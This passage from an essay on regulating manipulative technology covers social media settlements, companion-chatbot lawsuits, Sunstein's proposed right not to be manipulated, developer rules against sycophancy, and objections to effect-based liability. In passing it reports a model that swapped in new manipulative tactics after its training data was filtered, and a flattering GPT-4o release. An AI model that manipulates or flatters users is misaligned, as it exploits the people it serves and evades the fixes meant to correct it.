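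Part of the August settlement depended on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes to their own products, such as limits on daily screen time, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). A company that limits screen time may lose users to rivals that don't. Although the settlement arose from a claim about one company's wrongdoing, this condition is closer to Young's idea of a shared duty.

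Chatbot cases have produced less law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, a companion app, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product insofar as the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms, and a €5 million fine that Italy imposed on Replika under data protection law, citing its inadequate age checks. Age-check rules probably appeal to regulators because a regulator can prove that a check is missing without knowing why a chatbot talks as it does.

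### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein proposes a right not to be manipulated. He describes manipulation roughly as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. People who care most about autonomy have an obvious reason to recognise a moral right against it. Sunstein thinks people who care only about welfare should too, because a manipulator usually knows less than his target about what would make that person's life go well.

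He is more cautious about the law, because a general ban would be vague and cover too much of ordinary life, and the law doesn't forbid every lie either. He would start with particular practices that take people's money or time without their real consent, such as hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, and he compares these to theft.

The word "trickery" suggests an intent to trick, so the moral right fits best with the view that manipulation requires an aim. The legal proposals don't depend on that view, since an inspector can count the steps needed to cancel a subscription without asking whether a designer or an automated test chose them. Lists of banned practices are less useful against a model that keeps learning, because it may replace one tactic with another, as the booking model did when Williams and colleagues filtered its training data. Legislators would face the same problem,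 and they work more slowly than researchers filtering data.

### What developers tell their models

Leading developers publish rules that cover both what their models aim to do and how they behave. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It also prohibits sycophancy, and a model that flatters people breaks that rule whatever the reason.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mainly restricts the means of influence. Claude may change someone's mind with evidence, arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason. The constitution also restricts aims, because Claude must not try to maximise engagement, and effects, because it accepts only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection.

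Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has listed harmful manipulation among the capabilities that call for extra precautions. The framework binds the company rather than the model, and its test is how much harm a model could do by changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

A rule against having an agenda doesn't cover a model that flatters users without one. Flattery needs its own rule, which works only if someone tests for it. OpenAI already had such a rule when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Outsiders generally can't enforce these documents, but they could still matter in a negligence case, because a developer that has published a rule against sycophancy can hardly claim it didn't foresee the danger.

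### The case against judging by effects

The most serious practical objection to effect-based rules is that causation is hard to prove. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 teenagers would have a mental health crisis in a given year without a certain feed, and 15 in 1,000 do with it. The feed causes 5 of the 15 crises, but nobody can tell which 5. For each of the 15 teenagers, the chance that the feed caused the crisis is one in three, and civil courts usually require a claimant to show that her claim is probably true. On these figures all 15 would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 5 crises it caused. In general, a product has to more than double a risk before a claimant can win such a case on statistics alone.

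This is a good objection to relying on individual lawsuits, but a regulator doesn't need to identify the victims. It could base a fine on the five extra crises, or a court could award each of the 15 a third of her losses. Evidence is also easier to get than companies sometimes suggest. A platform that tests which version of its feed keeps people watching longest could use the same tests to find out which version leaves them worse off. But it has little reason to do so if the results can be used against it, so an effect-based rule needs to include a duty to test.

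Another objection is that companies will remove whatever might be blamed, including things that help people. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, shows the difficulty. It would require chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that developers would have to predict when attachment will turn into dependency, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The proposal would also stop these chatbots from reusing what a child told them in earlier conversations. But a chatbot that can't use last night's conversation about suicide may miss the danger a child is in today. The proposal makes an exception for safety, but a system can't always identify in advance which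 remarks will matter later.

A high threshold for harm reduces this chilling effect. Under the Commission's guidelines, Article 5(1)(a) doesn't cover even a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and it wouldn't cover the accurate warning about blood pressure pills either. But a high threshold also leaves smaller harms unregulated. The proposal sets a much lower threshold for children's companions, and Roeingh's worries about it seem justified. He also notes that the proposal doesn't expressly address how developers train their models, although training may be what makes a chatbot agreeable enough to depend on. A rule about training, such as a ban on rewarding a children's chatbot for longer conversations, could be easier to follow than one that requires developers to predict whether users will become attached.

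Finally, it seems unfair to punish a company for something it could not have foreseen. The Commission largely avoids this problem by reading Article 5(1)(a) to take foreseeability and precautions into account, but that also makes the rule less effect-based than its wording suggests. Supporters of liability without fault answer that compensation isn't a punishment, and that someone has to bear the loss even when neither the developer nor the man with the café could have foreseen it. They argue that this should be the developer, who earned money from the product and can spread the cost over millions of customers. That is a reasonable argument for compensation but a poor one for a fine of 7% of turnover. The new EU liability rules adopt this approach only in part, since they normally excuse a developer if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers can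 no longer use that excuse for flattery, because researchers and OpenAI have publicly described how training on users' approval can produce it.
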